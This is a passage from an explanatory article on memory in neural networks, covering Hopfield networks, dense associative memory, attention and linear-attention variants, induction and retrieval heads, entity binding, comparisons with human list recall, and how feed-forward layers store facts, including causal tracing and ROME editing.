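Even well below the limit, a network has stable states that nobody stored. Reversing every unit of a gives (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same energy as a, so the network settles there just as readily from a nearby cue. Blends are a more interesting case. Add a third pattern to the example,

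c = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1)

and let every unit take the state it has in at least two of the three patterns. The result is

m = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1).

This state differs from each stored pattern in two positions, yet it is stable. The inputs to the first two units are +9 and the inputs to the rest are −1, so no unit changes. Its energy is −12, compared with −20 for each stored pattern. A user who sees only the final state can't tell such a blend from a stored pattern, because the network stops at both.

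With random patterns, stable blends of three patterns exist only below about 0.03 patterns per unit, according to Amit and colleagues. Storing more patterns adds noise, which destroys the shallow valleys first. Another kind of false memory, which doesn't particularly resemble any pattern, exists at every load. Between 0.051 and 0.138 patterns per unit, these false memories have lower energy than the real ones. Recall still works from a good cue because the network settles into the nearest valley, even if it isn't the deepest.

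Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reversal, 10% in a state with no obvious meaning and 5% very close to a stored pattern. When he started from damaged patterns, the network found the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time with up to five units wrong, but only 20% of the time with twelve wrong. Similar patterns also tend to merge. Two patterns that differed in 30 of 100 units usually stayed separate, while two that differed in 10 often fused into one.

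Adding patterns beyond the network's limit eventually makes all of them unrecoverable. To prevent this, Hopfield suggested restricting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3, so that new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and only the recent ones remain recoverable.

He also overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns. None of the patterns was stable, so the network could recall none of them. But when he started it from one of the 500, the units changed state more slowly at first than when he started it from an unfamiliar pattern, and this difference was enough to tell the two apart most of the time. Recognition was therefore possible without recall, but the sign of familiarity was in the activity of the whole network, and some further mechanism would have to measure it before it could affect behaviour.

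### Keeping every pattern and sharpening the match

One way to reduce interference is to make the best-matching pattern count for much more than the others. In a dense associative memory, which Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, the energy is

E = −[F(ξ¹·s) + F(ξ²·s) + … + F(ξᴷ·s)]

where ξ·s is the overlap between a stored pattern and the current state. With F(x) = x²/2 this is Hopfield's original network again, apart from a constant. Higher powers, F(x) = xⁿ/n, exaggerate the differences between overlaps.

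In the two-pattern example, the damaged a has an overlap of 7 with a and −1 with b, not counting the first unit, which is the one to be updated. The original network adds these to get 7 − 1 = 6. With n = 4, it adds their cubes instead to get 343 − 1 = 342. The network reaches the same answer, but b now has almost no influence on it.

Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, work out what this does to the noise. For random patterns, the variance of the noise is

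(2n − 3)!! × K × Nⁿ⁻¹

where !! means the product of the odd numbers up to that point. The signal grows to about Nⁿ⁻¹, so at a fixed ratio of signal to noise the number of patterns K can grow in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹ as well. If we ask for the same ratio that the original network has at its limit, 100 units can hold about 14 patterns with n = 2 and about 460 with n = 3. An exponential F does better still. Farooq (2025), in *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks*, credits Demircigil and colleagues with the proof that its capacity grows exponentially with the number of units.

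The extra capacity requires more storage. Hopfield's network stores all its patterns in a single table of weights, 4,950 of them for 100 units, however many patterns it has seen. To compute a sum of cubes or exponentials, a network needs the overlap with each pattern separately, so in effect it has to keep them all. For 460 patterns, that is 46,000 numbers, and each new pattern adds 100 more.

### The same update in attention

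The version closest to transformers appeared in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), by Ramsauer and colleagues. Their states can be any real numbers, not just ±1, and all units update together. The network first turns its overlaps with the stored patterns into weights that add up to 1,

p_μ = exp(β ξᵘ·s) / [exp(β ξ¹·s) + … + exp(β ξᴷ·s)]

where μ is the number of the pattern, and then replaces its state with the weighted average

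s_new = p₁ξ¹ + p₂ξ² + … + p_K ξᴷ.

The first step is the softmax function, and β determines how strongly it favours the best match.

Take the damaged a once more. Its full overlaps with a and b are 6 and −2. With β = 1/√8, about 0.354, these become 2.12 and −0.71, and the softmax turns them into weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. The new state is

0.94a + 0.06b ≈ (1, 1, 0.89, 0.89, −0.89, −0.89, −1, −1).

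One step has repaired the first unit, but it has also mixed in a little of b where the two patterns disagree.

The formula for attention in a transformer is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where each row of Q is a query, each row of K a key, each row of V a value, and d is the length of a key. If the query is the cue, and the keys and values are both the stored patterns, one row of this formula is the update above with β = 1/√d. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states the condition precisely: the match is with a single attention head whose projections, the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, are identity matrices, which leave their input unchanged.

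A real head has separate keys and values. Suppose a text mentions two ferries, and the position with key a has a value that carries "October" while the position with key b has one that carries "May". For a query equal to our damaged a, the head adds 0.94 of the October vector and 0.06 of the May vector to the residual stream. (Jia and colleagues also describe feed-forward layers as key-value memories, but there the keys and values are weights.)

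### How far the match with attention goes

The match holds for a single step, but a Hopfield network normally takes many. If we apply the update repeatedly in the example, the weights move from 0.94 and 0.06 to about 0.91 and 0.09 and stay there, so the network settles on a blend that is mostly a. With β = 1 it would settle almost exactly on a. With β below 0.25 it would end at an even mixture of a and b, no matter how clear the cue was. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* says the network can settle on an average of all patterns, an average of some of them, or a single pattern. It also reports that the heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average all the patterns, which does not recall any one of them.

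Passing an input through a transformer's layers differs from repeating the update, because each layer has its own projections and computes new keys and values. In the picture of the rolling ball, the landscape changes after every step. The number of layers also fixes the number of steps, whereas Krotov and colleagues emphasise that an associative memory can run for longer on a harder cue.

The guarantee that the energy falls also requires the network to use the same stored patterns for matching and reading out, but trained transformers learn a separate projection for each. Farooq constructs an energy function whose minimum is the output of ordinary attention, but his first version treats the attention weights as already known. A function like this can be written for the output of any computation, so it is not evidence that a trained head stores patterns as energy minima.

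Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, found another difference. The modern Hopfield model has a second set of variables, a hidden state h, which contains the overlaps with the stored patterns and normally adjusts gradually. Ordinary attention results only if h adjusts at once and nothing of the old state carries over to the next step. Masumura and Taki put the gradual adjustment back, so that each layer n uses a running average of the attention scores,

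h_n = α h_{n−1} + (1 − α) q_n K_nᵀ

and applies the softmax to h_n. They also let a fraction α of the old residual stream carry over in the same way, and set α to 0.5.

They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with and without this change and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The change lowered perplexity from 22.87 to 20.70 in the small model and from 20.85 to 19.61 in the medium one. With the newer LLaMA design, the improvements on three datasets were only between 1% and 2%. Among the image models, the smallest got slightly worse on one of the standard tests, while the largest gained almost three percentage points.

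So the Hopfield model led to a useful modification, but the modified transformer doesn't necessarily recall better. Masumura and Taki attribute the gains mainly to the vectors at different positions staying more distinct in deep layers. They also dropped the requirement that the matrices for matching and reading be equal, and leave open whether their version has an energy. Their results count against treating standard attention as a complete Hopfield network, because standard attention lacks a variable that turned out to matter.

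### Writing to a state of fixed size

The other way to deal with interference is to keep the memory the same size and write to it more carefully. Linear attention is the simplest example. It drops the softmax, which means that the model can add up the past before it knows the query. For every token, it adds the outer product of the value v and the key k to a matrix S:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

When a query q arrives, the model multiplies it by the matrix:

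S q = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (k_t·q) v_t

This is Hopfield's weight rule with separate keys and values. If all keys have length 1 and the query equals key j, the result is

v_j + the sum over all other tokens i of (k_i·k_j) v_i.

The second term is the interference. It is zero if the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such keys.

Linear attention gives a noticeably worse answer than softmax attention in the earlier example. After we scale the patterns and the cue to length 1, the similarities 6 and −2 become 0.75 and −0.25, and these are the final weights. The head returns 0.75 of the October vector minus 0.25 of the May vector, instead of 0.94 and 0.06. Hopfield had criticised the linear memories of his time for the same weakness. He pointed out that a cue made of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another produces a meaningless 60–40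 mixture of the two outputs, whereas his own network would usually settle on the first. (Some versions of linear attention transform the keys and queries to prevent negative weights, which doesn't remove the mixing.)

The delta rule improves the writing. Before the model stores a new value, it checks what the matrix currently returns for that key and adds only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

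Here β_t is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes from the current token. If a text gives the ninth of October as the ferry's last day and later corrects it to the second of November, and both dates are stored under the same key, linear attention returns the sum of the two dates. The delta rule with β_t = 1 returns the second of November exactly, because it removes the old date while writing the new one.

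It cannot prevent interference between keys that are similar but not identical. Suppose key k₁ has the value v₁, and the model then writes v₂ under a key k₂ whose overlap with k₁ is 0.5. Key k₂ now returns exactly v₂, but k₁ returns 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂, so the newer memory has partly overwritten the older one.

Gating lets the model forget selectively. Before each write, the model multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token, so it can keep the state during an important passage and clear it when the topic changes. If the factor were always 0.99, a trace would shrink to about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and to less than 1% after 500. Mamba similarly uses decay factors that depend on the input, and Gated DeltaNet combines gating with the delta rule. Hopfield restricted the weights for the same purpose, but his network forgot at a rate that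 did not depend on the content.

The delta rule is also a form of learning, because it is one step of gradient descent, with step size β_t, on the error ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², which measures how badly the matrix returns the value for the current key. Some researchers have therefore replaced the matrix with a more capable model that trains while the main model reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a small neural network and changes its weights more when the incoming text is surprising, as measured by the gradient of the error. Because these weights change with every text, we count them as a running state and not as part of the fixed weights. A network can represent more complicated relations between keys and values than a matrix can, but its size is still fixed.

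Newer designs enlarge the state without reading all of it at each step. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) describes two from 2026, FwPKM and Sparse Delta Memory. In both, each head has a fixed number m of slots and selects among them with two lists of √m scores, so a head with 10,000 slots computes 200 scores. Another 2026 design, by Cui, adds a small store of exact key-value pairs to Gated DeltaNet to keep what the running state would lose.

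### What fixed-size states can copy and recall

A matrix of fixed size limits how much a network can copy. A 64-by-64 matrix of 16-bit numbers contains 65,536 bits. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each token of a random sequence takes 16 bits, so the matrix cannot preserve every sequence of more than 4,096 tokens, whatever method is used to write to it. Real models have many such matrices, and ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, but any fixed size still imposes a limit. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues argued against fixed-size states and reported that transformers copied text better than state space models, the family that includes Mamba.

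Brösamle's experiments compare more recent designs. In the first, a model reads a list of random pairs of tokens and then has to give the second member of each pair when it sees the first. The models are tiny, with two layers of one head each and vectors of 64 numbers. The transformer with softmax attention could handle many pairs, while Gated DeltaNet failed once there were too many for its state. But the transformer didn't find a solution when trained directly on long lists, so Brösamle had to start it on short ones and lengthen them in stages.

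He also tested his own design, which takes sharpening to the extreme. It turns each query and key into a string of +1s and −1s. A head then copies from the latest earlier position whose key matches the query exactly, or returns zeros if there is none. Trained only on lists of eight pairs, it recalled lists of 4,096 almost perfectly. Near matches contribute nothing, so the head has no interference in Hopfield's sense, but it also couldn't use our damaged cue, which differs from a in one unit.

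The second set of experiments used language models trained on web pages, with up to 834 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Brösamle looked at rare two-word phrases that appear twice in a document, such as parts of names, and measured how well each model predicted the second word when the phrase reappeared. He then replaced the first appearance with random tokens and measured again to see how much it had helped. When the two appearances were farthest apart, the first made the right word about twice as probable for Gated DeltaNet and about eight times as probable for the exact-match model, and the softmax transformer did better than either. At short distances, Gated DeltaNet did better than the exact-match model.

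In the last test, a seven-digit number is hidden among many repetitions of the same sentence, and the model has to reproduce it at the end. The softmax transformer was almost perfect up to about 16,000 tokens, whereas Gated DeltaNet failed on the longer texts. Its state has enough room for the number, which takes only about 23 bits, so presumably later writes to the state corrupted the number or the model never stored it clearly enough. Better training might fix that without a larger state, so this result is weaker evidence of a basic limit of fixed-size memory than the test with random pairs.

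The exact-match design predicts ordinary text only about as well as a softmax transformer with 55 to 57% of its parameters, and on harder retrieval tests both it and Gated DeltaNet rarely produced the answer. A model can also get better at predicting text without getting better at recall. When Brösamle trained a small exact-match model on five times as much text, its predictions improved overall, but its recall of rare phrases got worse at every distance.

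Developers of large models have mostly responded by combining the two kinds of memory, as in Jamba and, in 2025, MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear. The fixed-size layers reduce the computation needed to process long texts, and the attention layers can still retrieve the exact wording.

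## How does a language model find something it read earlier in the same text?

An attention head copies from positions whose keys match its query, but the word a model should write next usually doesn't resemble the word it has just read. Suppose a text mentions the "Orrin ferry" and repeats the word "Orrin" a page later. The model should then copy "ferry", but a head that only matched "Orrin" with "Orrin" would copy the earlier "Orrin" instead. To get "ferry", the model has to link each word to the one before it, which takes two heads in different layers.

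### Induction heads

If we treat each word in the text "The Orrin ferry was late so we missed the Orrin" as one token, "Orrin" is at positions 2 and 10, and "ferry" is at position 3.

In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 3 uses its own position as the query and matches the key of position 2. It copies the vector for "Orrin" into the residual stream at position 3, which now contains "ferry" and a record that "Orrin" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at position 10 uses the current word, "Orrin", as its query, and its keys come from these records. Position 3 is the best match, so the head copies "ferry" from there, which raises its probability as the next word.

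*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a second version that finds the same word by position. A duplicate-token head at position 10 finds the earlier "Orrin" and copies its position, 2. The induction head uses that position as its query, matches the position right after it, and copies "ferry". Researchers have found both versions in small transformers with two layers of attention. Heads in large models probably behave in more complicated ways.

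Neither version depends on what the words mean, so researchers can look for induction heads with lists of unrelated words. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. If a(i, j) is the weight a head at position i gives to position j, its induction score is

[a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1).

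A head's score is the average attention weight that a token in the second copy of a text gives to whatever followed the same token in the first copy. In GPT-2 Small, the head that Ji-An and colleagues ranked highest attends mostly to the start of the text during the first copy, when there is nothing to match, and mostly to the correct tokens during the second. But in the four larger models that Bajaj and colleagues tested, most heads within a model had similar scores, so an "induction head" there is one near the top of a ranking rather than a separate kind of component.

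### Copying a text that repeats itself

If the text also mentions "Orrin castle", matching "Orrin" alone isn't enough to choose between "ferry" and "castle". Matching several words at once often helps. The paper *Repeat After Me* proves that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings this way, as long as no short sequence appears twice in the string.

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) dropped that condition. Their hardest case is a string of one repeated letter, where the next letter is easy to write but the last few letters don't show when to stop. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random strings almost perfectly. This is a good current result for exact recall, although 3,000 letters is short for these models, and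 finding one fact in a whole book is a different task. With long runs of the same letter, the models often stopped too early or went on far too long. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of its 250 trials with a single repeated letter, but never did so with random strings.

Guo and colleagues also proved that some transformers must fail at this. The proof covers models whose only position information is a number added to each attention score. This number depends on distance and stops changing beyond a certain distance. The simplest case is a model with no position information at all. The proof assumes that the computer adds the softmax terms from left to right and rounds after each addition.

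If a calculator keeps only three significant digits and we keep adding 1, the total gets stuck at 1,000, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. The same thing happens when attention adds identical terms over a long run of the same letter. With p-bit numbers, the total must stop changing after at most 2ᵖ additions. The layer's output then stays the same for the rest of the run, so the next layer receives identical inputs and its totals eventually stop changing too. Once this has happened in every layer, the model makes the same prediction however much longer the run gets. If it correctly writes the last letter of the copy, it must keep writing that letter, because its prediction can't change to "stop".

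Adding more heads or longer vectors doesn't help. With exact arithmetic, however, the length of the run could still affect the output. The proof also doesn't cover rotary encodings, which most current models use to represent position. The failures of GPT-5.5 and the others look like the ones in the proof but may have another cause.

Guo and colleagues' solution is to match by position instead of content. Their two-layer design labels each token with its distance from a marker at the start of the original or of the copy. After writing k letters, the model retrieves whatever is at distance k + 1 in the original, which is either the next letter or the end marker. To store large distances with little precision, the design keeps only their remainders after division by small primes. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, a distance of 1,000 becomes 0, 6, 10 and 12. No other distance below 5,005, the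 product of the primes, gives the same four remainders.

Models of this design, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, copied strings up to that length without errors. Accuracy on random strings averaged 98% for lengths between 2,008 and 5,000 and fell to 0.35% at 5,008. This drop just past 5,005 is strong evidence that the trained models were using the remainders. Six-layer transformers with rotary encodings copied 97% of random strings near the longest training length but only 26% of strings made of one repeated letter, with large differences between training runs. So ordinary designs have trouble with repetition even where the proof doesn't apply.

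### Retrieval heads

A question rarely repeats the exact words that come just before its answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that find the answer without that repetition. They inserted a sentence into a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One inserted sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

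While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token occurs in the planted sentence and the head gives its greatest weight to that occurrence. The retrieval score is

number of different tokens credited / number of tokens in the planted sentence.

A score of 0.9 on a ten-token sentence means the head pointed to nine of the tokens as the model wrote them. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placing the sentence at ten depths. They call any head that averages more than 0.1 a retrieval head. Only about 3 to 6% of heads meet that threshold, and fewer than 1% score above 0.5. Between 45 and 73% score zero.

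A version of Llama 2 7B trained for long texts scored 63.6 on the planted-sentence test when its 20 top-scoring heads were disabled, and 94.7 when 20 random heads were disabled instead. With some of its retrieval heads disabled, the model might recall Dolores Park but leave out the sandwich. When all the main ones were disabled, it recommended things like visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Its answers remained fluent, which suggests it filled the gap with something plausible about San Francisco from its weights. When it made such errors, the remaining retrieval heads tended to attend to the first few tokens of the text, which contain nothing useful.

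Disabling these heads in Mistral 7B also hurt its answers to questions about recent news articles. It did little harm when the model answered general-knowledge questions without writing out its reasoning. This is good evidence that recall from the current text and recall from the weights depend on partly different components. But disabling retrieval heads also damaged step-by-step solutions to maths problems, because the model has to keep returning to the numbers in the question. In one case, it had to add up the prices of trousers and shoes, but invented prices instead of using the ones in the question.

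Llama 2 already had these heads before it was trained on long texts, and that training changed their scores little. However, the detection method only finds heads that point to the exact word the model is writing, so it could miss a head that retrieves a fact the model then puts in other words. The models are also old, and the share of such heads may differ in current ones.

### Which property belongs to which thing

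A model can find the right passage and still mix up the things in it. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model must connect him with Thailand, not France.

They propose that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country. Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. In symbols, the activations at a name e and a country a in pair k are

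name: f(e) + b(k)
country: g(a) + c(k)

where f and g encode the words themselves and b and c encode the label. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same label.

If the label is a separate part of a sum, researchers should be able to change it without changing the word. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the labels, c(1) − c(0). In a new text, they added this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should swap the two countries' labels. They did the same for the names.

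In LLaMA 30B, the accuracies were:

| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing part of the experiment. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the correct pairs, whereas a second intervention should have made the results worse if the first had merely damaged the activations. Using random vectors instead of the label differences had almost no effect.

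In another test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encodings as if the two names had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. The label is therefore not just the word's position in the text. They found such labels in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how such labels lead to an answer. It uses stories about two characters who don't see each other's actions. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

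In a mechanism called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token next to some useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token where the model needs that content. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload. In an induction circuit, by contrast, a previous-token head passes information about a word only to the next word. Since the model reads the story before the question, it can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can store addresses that make many answers easy to find.

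The model uses two lookbacks here. It first matches Carla and the cup with the labels stored at the drinks, which gives "the second drink" but not yet the word "coffee". It then uses "the second drink" as a pointer to retrieve "coffee".

To test this, the researchers used another story, in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is the first drink, "tea". They copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original run, one layer at a time. From about layer 56 of Llama-3-70B onwards, the patched model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the word that the pointer "first drink" refers to in the original one. At these layers, then, the activation specifies which word to recall without containing the word.

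The experiments used 80 stories, and the model had answered correctly on all of them before the intervention, so the results show how it succeeds in simple cases but not what happens when it answers incorrectly. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), retrieval by order becomes less reliable as a text mentions more groups of things, and models combine it with two other mechanisms.

### Human memory for lists

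In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. They tend to remember the beginning and end of the list best. After recalling one word, they are likely to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than before it. After the tenth word, for example, the most probable next word is the eleventh, followed by the ninth, the twelfth and the eighth. Psychologists plot these probabilities against the lag, the distance in the list from the word just recalled.

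The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this pattern by a mental context that changes slowly as the list goes on. At word i, the context is

t_i = ρ t_{i−1} + β t_i^in

where t_i^in is the context that the word brings with it, β sets how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the vector at length 1. The model associates each word with the context at that moment. Recalling a word also brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring words and so helps to recall them. With β = 1, the context changes completely at each word and the model recites the list in order. With β around 0.7, it skips and jumps about as people do.

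Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR can be written as a two-layer transformer with the second kind of induction head, which uses position to find the earlier word. CMR's first set of associations links the current word to the context in which it appeared before, just as the duplicate-token head links it to its earlier position. A second set links that context to the word that came next.

They then fitted CMR's curves to the attention scores of heads in 12 models. For the best induction heads, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for bell-shaped curves with the same number of parameters. The fitted values of β were similar to those for people. In most models, disabling the 10% of heads most like CMR reduced the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text more than disabling random heads did.

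This similarity is real but limited. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation can't show that the human-like pattern makes these heads useful. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process positions in parallel. And the curves describe attention scores before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between scores. A head could therefore prefer several neighbours in a human-looking way at that stage and still copy almost entirely from one of them.

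### What came next, and little else

Bajaj and colleagues looked at the models' predictions instead. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word in the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of every other word coming next. Averaging over 5,000 random orders removed the effects of meaning. Most models favoured only the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. The probabilities for the other words were nearly equal, although in some models they rose slightly near the end of the list. A model with human-like recall would have favoured all the words near the repeated word.

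Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced this preference. In the chat-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the next word in the list fell from 0.42% with one induction head removed to 0.02% with 100 removed. In the chat-tuned Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Removing random heads usually increased the preference, perhaps because some of those heads suppress it. The untuned Gemma 2, which had the strongest preference at 7.1%, was an exception. Removing 100 random heads reduced the probability to 0.5%, almost as far as removing induction heads did, which weakens the case that induction heads in particular cause the preference.

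Llama 3.1 had hardly any preference to begin with. Yet when the prompt contained examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, the chat-tuned Llama moved from one letter to the correct next one 98% of the time. So a model with a flat curve in the first experiment may still be able to recall a list in order. Unlike people in a memory test, the model had no instructions in that experiment. Removing 50 induction heads cut Llama's success rate to 28%, while removing 50 random heads cut it to 90%. Removing 100 heads of either kind ruined its recall.

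The preference for what came next doesn't require a transformer. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports it in four transformers, two Mamba models and RecurrentGemma, which combines a recurrent state with attention to nearby tokens. Removing the 5% of channels in Mamba's state space blocks that seemed most important for this behaviour reduced it by 98%, while removing random channels reduced it by 6%. The researchers had selected the important channels by their estimated effect on the same prediction, so a large drop is unsurprising. The result suggests that the effect depends on a small part of the network, but not that this part works like an induction head.

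Another experiment tested whether models can keep similar episodes apart. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. All five had the same middle token, but each had its own first and last tokens. Given the first two tokens of one episode, most models rated its last token the most probable. They also gave some extra probability to the last tokens of the other episodes, much as people confuse similar episodes.

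Earlier research found that models use information at the beginning and end of a prompt better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". People likewise remember the beginning and end of a list better. The effect is common in language models but not universal. The abstract of *Beyond Semantics* reports the weakest recall for episodes in the middle, but the paper's detailed results are more mixed. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma generally did best with episodes near the end, whereas the two Mamba models had trouble with some of those.

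The models' memory most resembles human memory in how one item cues another. In both, recall favours the forward direction, depends on position in the list and suffers from interference between similar episodes. They differ in what the cue brings back. Indiana University's page on this research describes human recall as restoring the surrounding context, including items that came before the cue. The models mostly continue from the cue to the next item, which suits predicting text and copying it word for word.

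## How do a model's weights hold what it saw in training?

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" even if the prompt does not mention Seattle. Attention heads cannot copy the word from the earlier text, so it has to come from the weights. Most research on how this works has started with the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

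### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer has nearly the same form as attention, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) showed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Apart from some constants, it computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·k_m)v_m

Here x is the layer's input at one position, the rows of K are keys and the rows of V are values. The function f, in its simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each key therefore responds to certain inputs, and the stronger its response, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the residual stream. These keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every text, unlike those in attention. The layer also has no softmax to make the entries compete, so hundreds can contribute at once.

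This formula describes any two-layer network of this kind, whatever it has learned, so it isn't evidence that the entries contain memories. To check whether they do, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 entries per layer, and picked 160 keys at random. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these examples and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the examples often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. Three similar examples were enough to count as a pattern, which is a low threshold, but the patterns together covered 65 to 80% of the examples.

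The researchers then converted each value into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the one that followed the key's best example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. So some entries link a pattern directly to a word that tends to follow it, but most do not.

A layer's output combines many entries, and entries do not correspond one-to-one with facts. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's entries, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle presumably depends on many entries that also help to store other facts.

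### From a question to its answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed about 1,200 facts through each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple".

The model first has to combine the pieces of the name. GPT-2, for example, splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last of these positions can attend to all the others. In the next step, which the experiments don't separate from the first, the early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject at that last position. To measure this, the researchers applied the logit lens there and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with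 4% for the average of the name's initial vectors in GPT-2. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Zeroing the output of the early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

At this point, the model has gathered many facts about the subject, but only one of them answers the question. The researchers blocked the last position of the prompt from attending to particular words. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject's name lowered it by up to 60%, and did so at later layers than blocking the relation. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and then use it to get the matching fact from the name.

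Attention heads in the upper layers carry out most of this final step. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer's average rank at the name was about 1,000th just before the heads moved it to the top, so they did more than copy the most prominent fact.

Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads. In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject directly to the answer. These results suggest that a model can use both feed-forward layers and attention to store the same fact, although Jia and colleagues present the two as competing hypotheses. The study covered only questions that the models answered correctly, and the logit lens gives a rough picture of early layers.

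### Causal tracing

The earlier paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tried to locate facts with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" instead of scrambling the prompt. The model can then no longer identify the subject, and "Seattle" becomes improbable. Next, the researcher restores one activation saved from a normal run and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

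Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring only feed-forward output recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention output recovered at most 1.6. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject when processing the last token of its name.

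If so, it should be possible to change a fact by changing the weights there. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes the layer's typical internal activation for "Space Needle" as the key k and searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

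where C records which directions other keys tend to use, so that the change disturbs them as little as possible. Without C, and with a key of length 1, this is the delta rule that some recurrent models use to overwrite an entry in their running state. In a test with 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time.

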